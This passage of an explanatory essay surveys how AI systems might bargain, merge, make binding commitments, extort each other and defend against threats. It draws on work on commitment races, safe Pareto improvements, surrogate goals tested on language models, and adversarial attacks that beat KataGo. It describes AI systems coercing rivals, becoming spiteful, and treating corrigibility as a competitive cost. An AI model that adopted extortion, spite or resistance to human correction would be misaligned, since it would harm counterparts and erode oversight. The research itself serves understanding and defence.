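The founders also have to agree on the weights. In the example, A must end up with between 1.3 and 1.5 of the total of 2, or one side would rather fight. Merging doesn't determine which point in this range to choose. The founders can't get the weights from the utility functions either, because doubling every number in a system's utility function leaves its preferences unchanged but doubles its influence on the average. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate what it could win by fighting, so they may have to inspect each other's strength before agreeing on weights.

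A weighted average may also lead to surprising decisions. Suppose each side's utility is proportional to its share of the prize, and the new system gives A's goal a weight of 0.7 and B's a weight of 0.3. The system will then give A everything, because each piece adds more to the average if A gets it, so B would rather fight. The same weights produce a 70:30 split if each side's utility is the logarithm of its share, because each extra piece then matters less the more a side has.

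Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gave an example of this problem. One AI wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn at least 60% into staples, and neither values a smaller amount. A merged system that maximised a weighted average of their utilities would pursue only the more promising goal, even if its chance of success were only slightly higher, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both AIs might accept a coin toss to choose the goal, but under standard decision theory a mixture of two options can't be better than both, so the merged system would have no reason to toss the coin. Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the usual definition might agree to merge only if their successor was not rational by that definition.

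Averaging beliefs can cause similar trouble. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and trying a combination costs a dollar that each could otherwise use to gain 2. Separately, each would try its own combination, because it expects to gain 2.7. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect to gain only 1.35 from trying one, and leave the safe alone. Since the AIs can foresee this, they refuse to merge.

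Clifton's version might avoid these problems, because a treaty can specify a fixed split, a coin toss or an attempt at both combinations. But the founders would then have to anticipate more of the situations their successor will face. Merging utility functions also requires the systems to have goals they can isolate and combine, which may be difficult for neural networks.

Some safety measures could also make binding promises harder. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* discusses corrigible systems, which let people shut them down or change how they work. Such a system apparently couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way, which might put it at a competitive disadvantage. Corrigibility also makes ordinary promises less reliable, since people who can change a system can make it break its word.

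### Why early systems might lack these means

Clifton worries that early AI systems may be able to fight before they can inspect each other, and the same worry applies to making binding promises. Until AI systems can also design complete successors and anticipate their own future conflicts, they may be little better than humans at solving commitment problems. Leskelä also thinks early systems could be poor at making commitments even if they are superhuman in other ways.

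Systems that have the necessary abilities may still not have time to use them. Clifton finds this most plausible early in a transition involving several AI systems.

In the preventive example, A has to decide whether to attack in the first period. If B can't finish a readable successor until the second, the promise comes too late. B could gain time by growing more slowly, since A has no reason to attack if it can see that its later chance of winning will stay above 0.4. But if a third system keeps growing at full speed, slowing down may leave B too far behind it.

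## Would systems rush to bind themselves before they look?

AI systems that can make binding promises might make them too early. An inspector can read the commitments another system has already made, but not the ones it will make later. Clifton therefore treats incompatible commitments as a separate cause of conflict, one that better disclosure and more credible promises would not remove.

Suppose two systems have 10 to divide, and each binds itself to demand either 6 or 4. If both demand 4, each gets 4 and 2 go unclaimed. If both demand 6, neither can back down, and the fight destroys all 10.

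| | Other demands 6 | Other demands 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand 6** | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |
| **Demand 4** | 4, 6 | 4, 4 |

Let p be the probability that the other side demands 6. Demanding 6 then yields 6(1 − p) on average, while demanding 4 always yields 4, so demanding 6 is better if p is below 1/3. In two equilibria, one side demands 6 and the other 4, but each side prefers the one in which it demands 6. If the systems are alike and nothing assigns them roles, the natural prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, where each demands 6 with probability 1/3 and gets 4 on average. They then clash one time in nine, even though neither side has private information and both keep their word.

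### Why reading first can be a disadvantage

Now suppose that one system can read the other's commitment before choosing its own. It can always avoid a clash by answering a demand of 6 with 4 and a demand of 4 with 6. But a counterpart that knows this will bind itself to demanding 6, which leaves the reader with 4. Each system would therefore rather commit first and make the other adapt. Kokotajlo describes the resulting commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*.

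The argument applies to agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a demand it can't change, even if the other side made the demand only because it expected the agent to give in. Which system counts as first depends on what each knows when it commits, not on the date. A system that binds itself in June without looking at its rival still moves first if the rival, which has been thinking since January, reads that commitment before making its own.

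Inspection can make the race worse. A resolution to demand 6 influences the other side only if they can read it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency might make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible. People also find it hard to bind themselves for life, but Kokotajlo expects that an AI system could do so by altering its own code.

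If both systems race, each commits before seeing the other's commitment, and they can clash again. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, and by then both have locked in their demands. The risk of a clash could also be much higher than one in nine, because if each side is confident that the other will yield, both demand 6 and are certain to clash.

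Haste may also lead to badly designed commitments. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than you would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they fight an all-out war. Both would have benefited from learning more before committing, but each had a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is big, and describes the essay's claims as weakly held.

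### Ways to commit more carefully

Making the demand conditional leaves the same problem. A system could demand 6 unless it finds that the other side has bound itself to 6, in which case it would settle for 4. This amounts to reading first and adapting, so a counterpart that expects it will bind itself to 6. DiGiovanni warns that AIs might foresee this and stick with unconditional demands.

Being able to read each other's code doesn't stop systems from binding themselves too early. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how two AI assistants with readable programs could fail to schedule a meeting. Each assistant's owner expects the other to submit a program that insists on its own preferred time but yields to a program that never yields. The best response is to submit a program that never yields. If both owners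 do this, the assistants never agree on a time, even though both owners would have preferred any available time to no meeting.

Clifton suggests layered commitments, in which systems whose demands clash try to resolve the clash through a second bargaining process, and a third if necessary. Suppose a first clash is harmless and the two systems play the division game again. The second round is worth 4 to each, so a system that demands 6 in the first round now gets 6 or 4, which is never worse than demanding 4. Both therefore demand 6, and the second round carries the same one-in-nine risk as before. Extra layers help if the systems don't raise their early demands in response, or if they learn something useful between rounds.

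A system could also choose its whole policy before learning anything about the other side, and follow it whatever it learns. Decision theorists call such a system updateless. Suppose the systems can also demand 5, and the reader adopts the policy of answering a demand of 6 with 6 and any lower demand with 5. A counterpart that foresees this would get nothing by demanding 6, so it demands 5, and the reader gets 5 instead of 4.

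This works only if the counterpart foresees the policy before binding itself. If it has already committed to 6 because it expected a softer opponent, both get nothing. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so systems might also race to become updateless. No real system can work out every consequence of a policy in advance, so it would still have to decide how long to think before adopting one.

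In April 2025 an online essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) wouldn't need to hurry. A system is at a disadvantage only if it learns what the other has committed to before committing itself, so it can refuse to model the other, think for as long as it likes, commit, and only then look. But if both systems do this, each commits without knowing the other's choice, as in the table above.

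The essay proposes punishing excessive demands gradually. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers a smaller one, until both sides are left with 47%. If both demanded 60%, the same rule would leave each with 20%, or 2 out of 10, instead of nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, however, because clashes would be milder, each side would demand 6 half the time, and each would still get only 4 on average.

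The essay's author lost confidence in the proposal within days. The first worry was that a system might accidentally imagine its counterpart accurately enough to be influenced by it. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but then noticed a potentially fatal flaw. A system that commits before looking has a reason to make an exception and yield to anyone who committed harshly without knowing about the exception. Yielding gets it 4 instead of 0 against such opponents, and doesn't encourage them, since they didn't know it would yield. But if systems make this exception, committing harshly in ignorance benefits those who do it, and the race may start again. The author still thought that gradual punishment could prevent a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster.

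### Making clashes less costly

Another approach lets the demands clash but makes the clash less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreed change in how a game is played that leaves no party worse off than under the default, however the default would have gone. For example, the two systems might agree to replace a real war with a simulated one and honour its outcome.

Suppose such an agreement makes a clash worth 1 to each side instead of 0. If each side still demands 6 with probability 1/3, they clash one time in nine, and each side's average payoff rises from 4 to 4.11. But a milder clash makes demanding 6 more tempting. If the other side demands 6 with probability p, demanding 6 now yields an average of 6(1 − p) + p, or 6 − 5p, which equals 4 when p is 2/5. If both sides adjust their demands to match, clashes become more frequent and the average payoff returns to 4.

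| | No agreement | Agreement, demands fixed | Agreement, demands adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of a clash to each side** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Chance that a side demands 6** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| **Chance of a clash** | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| **Average payoff** | 4 | 4.11 | 4 |

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the demands fixed by changing what the negotiators care about. In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each lets a commission decide whether to claim it. Normally both commissions would raise an army, and if both also claimed the desert, there would be a war. Instead, the countries tell them not to raise an army, and to treat an unarmed clash of claims as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same claims, but no war follows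 if both claim the desert.

In the division example, the owners would tell their AI negotiators to treat a clash as worth 0, although it is really worth 1. The negotiators would then demand 6 with probability 1/3, as before. Each owner's instruction takes effect only if the other owner gives the matching one. Otherwise, one owner could exploit the other, just as a country could profit by sending an army against an unarmed neighbour. The owners need to see each other's instructions, but they don't have to agree on a fair split or predict what the negotiators will do. They only have to assume that the negotiators ignore options that are always worse than another and play games with the same structure in the same way.

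*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies agreements that may need less inspection, because anyone watching the game can see if a player breaks its promise. One kind is disarmament, in which players promise not to take certain actions. But in the division example, an agreement that only makes clashes milder will always give the owners themselves a reason to demand more. The 6–4 splits already use up the whole 10, so the owners can't improve them to offset that incentive.

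In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) avoid this problem by adding an outside bettor. In the division example, the two sides could agree that if both demand 6, they won't fight and the bettor will get the whole 10. A one-in-nine chance of winning 10 is worth about 1.11, so the bettor might pay each side up to 0.56 in advance. The sides still get nothing from the division if both demand 6, and they keep the payment whatever happens, so neither has a reason to change its demand. Each gets about 4.56 on average. The arrangement requires a solvent bettor and a binding promise to hand over the prize.

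### Whether each side would agree

Everyone may be better off if all sides adopt a safe Pareto improvement, but each side still has to want to adopt it. DiGiovanni and colleagues examine this for systems that submit programs which can read each other. Their programs can renegotiate, as follows:

1. Each program contains a default, such as "demand 6".
2. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
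3. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
4. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AIs bargain over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, each makes the same demand as before. If the demands clash, each tries to take over without using the device, so the conflict still happens but doesn't destroy everything.

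DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to do worse by adding renegotiation to its program, if it is certain the other side won't punish it for doing so. They find such punishment implausible, because a program that doesn't renegotiate has no obvious reason to punish one that does. They also assume that an indifferent player will choose to renegotiate.

The players might still propose different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. To address this, a second design has each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on how the other program chooses its set. The programs then carry out an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under similar assumptions, players will choose programs that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome. In the division example, this is 4 as long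 as no split is more unequal than 6–4. If a 10–0 split is possible, the guarantee falls to 0 and is worthless.

Even a guarantee of 4 after a clash might not leave either side better off. If both sides kept their original demands, each would get 4.44 on average. But if a clash is worth 4, demanding 6 is never worse than demanding 4, so both sides might always demand 6. Each would then get 4, the same as without renegotiation.

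DiGiovanni recognises this as moral hazard, as when a driver takes more risks because he is insured, and considers two conditions that might prevent it. Under participation independence, a system makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins the agreement. The programs described above meet this condition because the players choose them independently. Under foreknowledge independence, a system also makes the same demand it would have made had it known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't join. A system that demands 6 more often because it expects milder clashes meets only the first condition. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second is necessary. The 2024 result therefore gives each side a reason to adopt renegotiation, but it doesn't ensure that they gain from it.

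The result also assumes that the players commit simultaneously and can verify exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't need simultaneous commitment, but this needs more checking. The second design also has a flaw, because it offers its fallback to any program of the same general type, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, though DiGiovanni has yet to confirm it formally.

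These agreements also have to be in place before a crisis. DiGiovanni worries that AI systems or their developers could accidentally rule them out, for example by making crude commitments too early. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. Its researchers' informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

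### Systems that don't mind fighting

All these remedies assume that both sides would rather avoid a clash. Clifton describes two kinds of agent for which this may be false. A spiteful agent wants to harm the other side, and an unforgiving one would rather punish the other side forever than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. Two unforgiving agents that want different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

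Clifton considers these extremes unlikely, but milder versions can also make conflict more likely. Suppose each system in the division example counts every unit the other gets as a loss of half a unit. Yielding to a demand of 6 is then worth only 4 − 3 = 1, instead of 4. In the symmetric equilibrium, each demands 6 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3, and they clash four times in nine. If each counts the other's gains as equally large losses to itself, no division of the 10 can make both better off than destroying it. Making the clash milder doesn't help either, because any gain for one is then an equal loss for the other.

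Training might make systems spiteful. Clifton points out that if developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system can benefit from sacrificing some of its own score to lower an opponent's. A system might also learn from how people behave in conflicts and pick up biases those people would disown. Developers could look for and remove training environments that encourage spite, or check trained systems for signs of it.

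A system that inspects a rival and finds spite at least knows what to expect. In the division example, a system that isn't spiteful could respond by demanding 4, which avoids a clash but gives the spiteful one 6. If both systems are spiteful enough to prefer a clash to yielding, each can read the other perfectly and still demand 6.

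## Does being readable invite threats and extortion?

When an AI system lets others read its code, they can see how it makes decisions, including how it responds to threats. If it gives in whenever that would be less bad than the threatened harm, being readable is like a shopkeeper putting up a sign that he will pay protection money. Readers learn that threats will work and how much they can demand.

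Extortion means gaining a concession by threatening a harm that the threatener would not otherwise want to inflict. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, both are worse off.

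### Threats, offers and deterrence

A car dealer also attaches a consequence to refusing to pay, since a customer who refuses gets no car. But that customer is no worse off than if the dealer had never existed, while Bob is worse off. Deterrence is harder to separate from extortion, because a state that commits to retaliating against an attack also commits to inflicting harm when doing so would be against its own interests. It differs from an extortionist in that it demands only to be left alone.

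These distinctions depend on what would have happened otherwise, and people disagree about that. For example, suppose an upstream system could build a dam that is worth 1 to it but would do 5 in damage to a system downstream. It offers not to build in exchange for 3. If it would otherwise have built the dam, the payment leaves both better off, since the upstream system gains 3 instead of 1 and the downstream system loses 3 instead of 5. If it drew up the plans only to be paid to drop them, the offer is extortion, even though the downstream system receives the same message in both cases.

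Inspection might help distinguish a threat from a trade, because the upstream system's code could show what it would do if nobody could pay. But an extortionist that expects an inspection could modify itself to really want a dam. Code also can't show who has a right to the water, and a downstream system that thinks it owns the river may regard even a sincere offer as extortion. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann considers it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade, and thinks that teaching AI systems to do it reliably may be a critical problem.

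### When a policy of refusal is worth its cost

Suppose a threatener demands 3, can inflict a harm of 5, and would lose 1 by carrying out the threat. Once it has made a binding threat, the target does better by giving in, because it loses 3 instead of 5. But the threatener reads the target's rule before deciding whether to make the threat. If the rule is to give in, every counterpart can gain 3 by threatening, so the target loses 3 in every encounter. If the rule is to refuse, a threatener gains nothing and loses 1, so a counterpart that responds to incentives leaves the target alone.

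Some counterparts may make threats no matter what they read, perhaps because they are spiteful or committed themselves earlier. If they make up a share c of all counterparts, a target that refuses loses 5c on average. Refusing is better than paying if 5c is less than 3, or c is below 0.6.

More generally, refusing is better if c is less than the demand divided by the harm. If only a fraction of counterparts would threaten a target that gives in, this threshold is multiplied by that fraction.

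| | Demand | Harm | Refusing is better if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| **Smaller demand** | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| **Greater harm** | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| **Only half would threaten a payer** | 3 | 5 | 0.3 |

Refusal is therefore hardest to justify against small demands backed by great harms.

The threatener's own cost affects these thresholds only if the target can visibly randomise. If the target pays with probability x, a threat earns 3x − (1 − x), or 4x − 1, on average, which is negative when x is below 1/4. So a target that pays slightly less than a quarter of the time still deters everyone who responds to incentives. It loses an average of about 4.5 instead of 5 to each threatener who doesn't, which raises the threshold from 0.6 to about 0.67. If carrying out the threat cost 3 instead of 1, the target could pay almost half the time, and the threshold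 would rise to about 0.75.

### When the target can read the threatener

A target that can read its counterparts can also tell which of them would threaten it regardless of how it responds. It could give in to those and refuse the rest, which would reduce its average loss from 5c to 3c. But this rule restarts the commitment race, because each of the others can read the rule and gain 3 by binding itself to threaten everyone. The target then loses 3 to every counterpart, as if it had never refused. To avoid this, the target has to refuse even those it knows won't back down, or work out which of them bound themselves only to exploit its rule.

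A threatener can also make its threat conditional on the target's policy of refusal. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates this with the letters of last resort, in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. The real letters are secret, but in the paper's story enemy spies can read them, and the enemy has already ordered its submarines to strike if the letters call for retaliation. A letter ordering retaliation would then cause the attack it was meant to deter, while a letter forbidding it would leave Britain vulnerable.

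If Britain could commit first, it could promise to renounce retaliation if its enemies did the same, and to attack pre-emptively if they didn't. The enemies would comply, and all the submarine crews could go home. So readable conditional commitments could enforce either blackmail or disarmament, depending on who commits first and what they demand.

### What visible preferences select for

Over time, readability could also change which kinds of system exist. Suppose some systems always pay when threatened, others always refuse, and developers keep copying whichever do best. If nobody can read the systems' rules, both kinds receive the same threats. A refuser loses 5 to each threat and a payer only 3, so refusers gradually disappear. If the rules are readable, refusers receive fewer threats, and they spread whenever c is below 0.6.

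Being readable can also help a system that makes threats. If targets can see that a system enjoys carrying out threats, it can extort money from those who would refuse to pay a system that minds the losses from following through.

In other games, visibility selects for cooperation. In the disk-sharing game from the first section, systems that can recognise their own kind do better than systems that always defect, because they cooperate only with each other. If they couldn't recognise each other, defectors would exploit them. A system that has to do well in many kinds of interaction might therefore become both more cooperative and more stubborn.

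Stubbornness may also survive alongside more reasonable behaviour. Clifton cites a bargaining model by Abreu and Sethi in which unforgiving agents can persist in a population if being more rational has a disadvantage.

### Why slightly better credibility can do more damage

Clifton warns that making commitments more credible could increase the total losses from conflict by encouraging systems to commit to threats more often. This could happen even if perfect credibility and disclosure would eliminate the problem. Clifton cites unpublished modelling by the Center on Long-Term Risk, but a small example shows how it could work.

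Suppose half of all targets would lose 5 if a threat were carried out, and the other half would lose 3.5. The threatener demands 3 and can't tell the two kinds apart. Targets can inspect the threatener to learn the probability that its commitment to carry out the threat will hold. They decide case by case instead of following a policy of refusal. The more vulnerable targets pay if that probability is above 0.6, and the others pay if it is above about 0.86.

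| Chance that the commitment holds | Who would pay | Does it threaten? | Encounters that end in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | Nobody | No | 0% |
| **0.7** | The vulnerable half | Yes | 35% |
| **0.9** | Everyone | Yes | 0% |

An improvement from 0.5 to 0.7 makes threats profitable, but half the targets still refuse, and the threatener carries out 70% of its threats against them. At 0.9 nobody refuses and the damage stops, although every target now loses 3. Better disclosure by the targets would also reduce the damage at 0.7, because a threatener that could see which targets would refuse would not threaten them.

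Dafoe and colleagues warn more generally that commitment makes threats credible as well as promises, and that understanding another party can help in exploiting its weaknesses as well as in cooperating with it. They still expect broad improvements in the ability to cooperate to do more good than harm, partly because equal gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out. They think this argument applies better to coercion that only moves wealth around than to coercion that destroys things. They also suggest that commitments requiring everyone's consent, such as contracts, may favour cooperation.

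Leskelä argues that threats may be harder to make credible than promises. If verifying a commitment takes effort, the target of a threat can refuse to make it, whereas someone who wants a deal will help. Similarly, a kidnapper would struggle to hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract obliging him to kill his hostages. The exception is simple automatic devices, such as a system that launches missiles when its sensors detect an attack, because a target can understand them without much help.

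Leskelä's argument is reassuring if each commitment needs its own inspection, but less so if systems routinely read each other's whole code before trading, because a target checking for promises will also see the threats.

### Commitments on blockchains

Software that makes binding, readable commitments already exists. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and its creator can't control it once it is running. On most blockchains anyone can read it. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) studies games in which players can deploy such contracts before they play. A contract can bind its owner to act irrationally in certain situations, which makes otherwise empty threats credible. Being able to deploy one first never hurts a player, because the player can always choose a contract that commits it to nothing.

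Landis and Schwartzbach analyse a simple game in which one player chooses whether to give a coin to a second player, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Normally the first player keeps the coin, because the second would never carry out a threat to trigger annihilation. But if the second player can deploy a contract that triggers it unless the first gives up the coin, the first player hands the coin over.

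When both players can deploy contracts, the leader's contract can also depend on which contract the other player chooses. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that the leader can then obtain an outcome the two players could reach together if it can also impose one that is worse for the other player. In the extortion example, the target loses 3 by paying and 5 if punished, so the leader could demand any amount below 5.

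No program can work out what every other program will do. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that an extortionist can get around this by demanding that its target deploy one particular contract and then checking for an exact match. Exact matching was a weakness in Howard's cooperative programs, but a target told exactly what to deploy is unlikely to get the text wrong.

Landis and Schwartzbach also compare two published designs for escrow, in which a neutral program holds a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. Only one is safe from this kind of attack. In the other, the seller can deploy a contract that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that arrived, and the buyer loses a deposit. Checking whether a game is safe is feasible for two players who can see each other's moves, but is computationally intractable in general. These results come from mathematical models, and Landis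 and Schwartzbach conclude only that contracts already in use may be vulnerable.

Real losses have come from a simpler form of exploitation, in which one side profits from reading the other's plan without having to threaten anyone. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), most of whom work for blockchain organisations, describe in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* how the operators who put transactions in order can see what other users are about to do. They can simulate the results and insert their own transactions just before or after someone else's. A dishonest auctioneer can do something similar when the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 10 and 6, the winner should pay 6, but an auctioneer who has read both bids can add a fake one of 9 and collect 9.

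Sun and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI agents learned to propose contracts to each other and one agent ended up with almost all the gains from cooperation. They expect deployed systems to compete for that position, for instance by disrupting communication so that others' commitments don't arrive. This is still a prediction for AI systems, though people and ordinary trading software already compete in similar ways.

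### Refusing, and recognising what to refuse

A visible policy of never giving in is the most direct defence, and the threshold shows when it is worth having. Baumann worries that threateners might punish targets for such policies, because they lose from them and want to discourage them. They would do so by harming something the target really values, as in the story of the submarine letters. Baumann doesn't consider this objection decisive, and accepts that refusal might turn out to be valuable.

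A system that refuses threats must also be able to recognise them. In early tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some language models seemed inclined never to give in. Others often gave in as readily to pointless threats as to real ones, even when the threat was to do something the target had no reason to care about, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspended an advertising campaign. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that models learned this from texts in which people rarely make threats without a reason. The tests used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer ones may behave differently. But anyone who could read that a system gives in to pointless threats would know they could extort it without finding something it cares about.

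One possible safeguard is a classifier, a component that blocks any option it judges to be exploitation of the system, but its mistakes can outweigh its benefits. If c is 0.2, the target loses 1 on average by refusing and 3 by giving in, so refusing saves it 2 per counterpart. Suppose it also receives ten sincere offers like the one about the dam for every such counterpart, and loses 2 each time it rejects one. A classifier that wrongly rejects more than one in ten of these offers then does more harm than good, even if it catches every threat.

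A readable classifier is also easier to fool. An opponent with a copy can try thousands of differently worded demands until it finds one that extracts the same 3 without triggering the classifier. The target could decide to treat any proposal found this way as exploitation, but it would have to know that the opponent had a copy. It could also keep revising the classifier, as long as it screens the revisions for attempts to exploit it.

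A classifier that learns from human behaviour may inherit human weaknesses, such as many people's willingness to pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative. Kidnapping is rare in most countries, largely because governments punish kidnappers, but powerful AI systems might have no such authority above them.

A perfect classifier stops threateners from profiting, but those who have already bound themselves to punish refusal will still do so. That punishment causes the loss of 5c in the example.

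### Giving threats a harmless target

Surrogate goals are meant to reduce that remaining loss. A surrogate goal is a harmless goal added to a system to draw threats away from what the system or its owner really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently suggested something similar.

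In Baumann's example, Alice worries that someone will threaten to kill her unless she hands over money. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and if she refuses to pay and the extortionist follows through, nobody dies.

A system that always refuses loses 1 on average when c is 0.2. If all the remaining threats were aimed at a surrogate goal, it would lose nothing of real value. A system that always pays would still lose 3 each time, because surrogate goals remove the harm from threats that are carried out but don't stop threats from extracting payment. Surrogate goals are a kind of safe Pareto improvement, since the threatener keeps its chance of getting paid.

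The threatener will accept the substitute only if it is at least as useful as the original threat. If making the sphere cost 2 instead of 1, a threatener that expected some refusals would rather threaten Alice's life. If the sphere were cheaper, threats would be more attractive, so Alice would face more of them. Baumann therefore thinks the costs should match as closely as possible, which is difficult because they change over time and differ between threateners. For example, better mining technology might make platinum spheres cheap. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, points out that a threatener may know things the target doesn't, such as how much its reputation would suffer from carrying out each threat. Inspecting the threatener might reveal some of this.

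The target also has to give in to both kinds of threat equally often. If it refuses threats against the sphere more often because it knows the sphere is harmless, threateners will go back to threatening its original goals. Even if it responds identically to both, a threatener has no reason to prefer the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the target slightly less willing to give in to threats against its original goals, but it would then also respond differently to a threatener that hadn't noticed the surrogate goal.

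A threatener might also threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests making Alice care about the size of the sphere, so that a threatener can do so by threatening a bigger one instead. A threatener may still gain more by threatening her life if that also frightens her relatives, who don't care about spheres.

Finally, the threatener has to believe that the surrogate goal is real. Once Alice has adopted it, she has a reason to hide it, because people who know about it can use it against her, so, Baumann notes, it is easier to announce the change before making it. If Alice is readable, the threatener could verify the goal by inspecting or simulating her. It would also have to check that the goal will last, because Alice now has a reason to delete it or to protect the sphere with yet another surrogate goal. If the threatener isn't convinced, it threatens her life as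 before, and she is no worse off than if she had never changed.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn an equivalent amount of its own money. They wanted a model to give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it normally gave in to the ordinary threat.

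Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, worked much better. So did a procedure with three steps:

1. The model decides whether the message contains a threat against the surrogate goal.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the message as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten message.

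The fresh conversation prevents the model from refusing just because it has the information that burning money won't hurt anyone. The procedure also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

The experiments tested only the target's side of the arrangement. No threatener had to verify the surrogate goal or choose between the two threats, and the scenarios set the costs to match. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

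## What does a system give up by letting others read it?

A system has reasons to keep its workings private even when nobody threatens it. A reader could search for its mistakes, see how much it would pay in a deal, or copy the methods that make it worth dealing with. Designing a system to be readable may also make it less capable.

### Mistakes become easier to find

The clearest evidence about mistakes comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs to beat it. These attackers could show KataGo's neural network any position and see its response but couldn't see its weights.

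Go programs usually improve by playing against themselves. The attacking programs instead trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from their own moves and using KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a KataGo that didn't look ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points.

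Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a second attacker, which lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but this attacker beat it in 97% of games. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it.

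KataGo's developers responded by starting some of its practice games from ring positions. The old attacker soon won almost nothing, but after more training it won 47% of games at 4,096 steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences against newly trained attackers, with these results at 65,536 steps per move:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
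|---|---|
| More practice from attack positions (KataGo's May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences did increase the resources an attack required. Searching further ahead also helps. In *Beyond the Board*, the research organisation FAR.AI reports that one attacker's win rate against KataGo's December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 search steps to 27% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack they already knew took few resources. New attacks were harder to stop, and the one that won 42% of games had used only about a quarter as much computing power as the program it beat.

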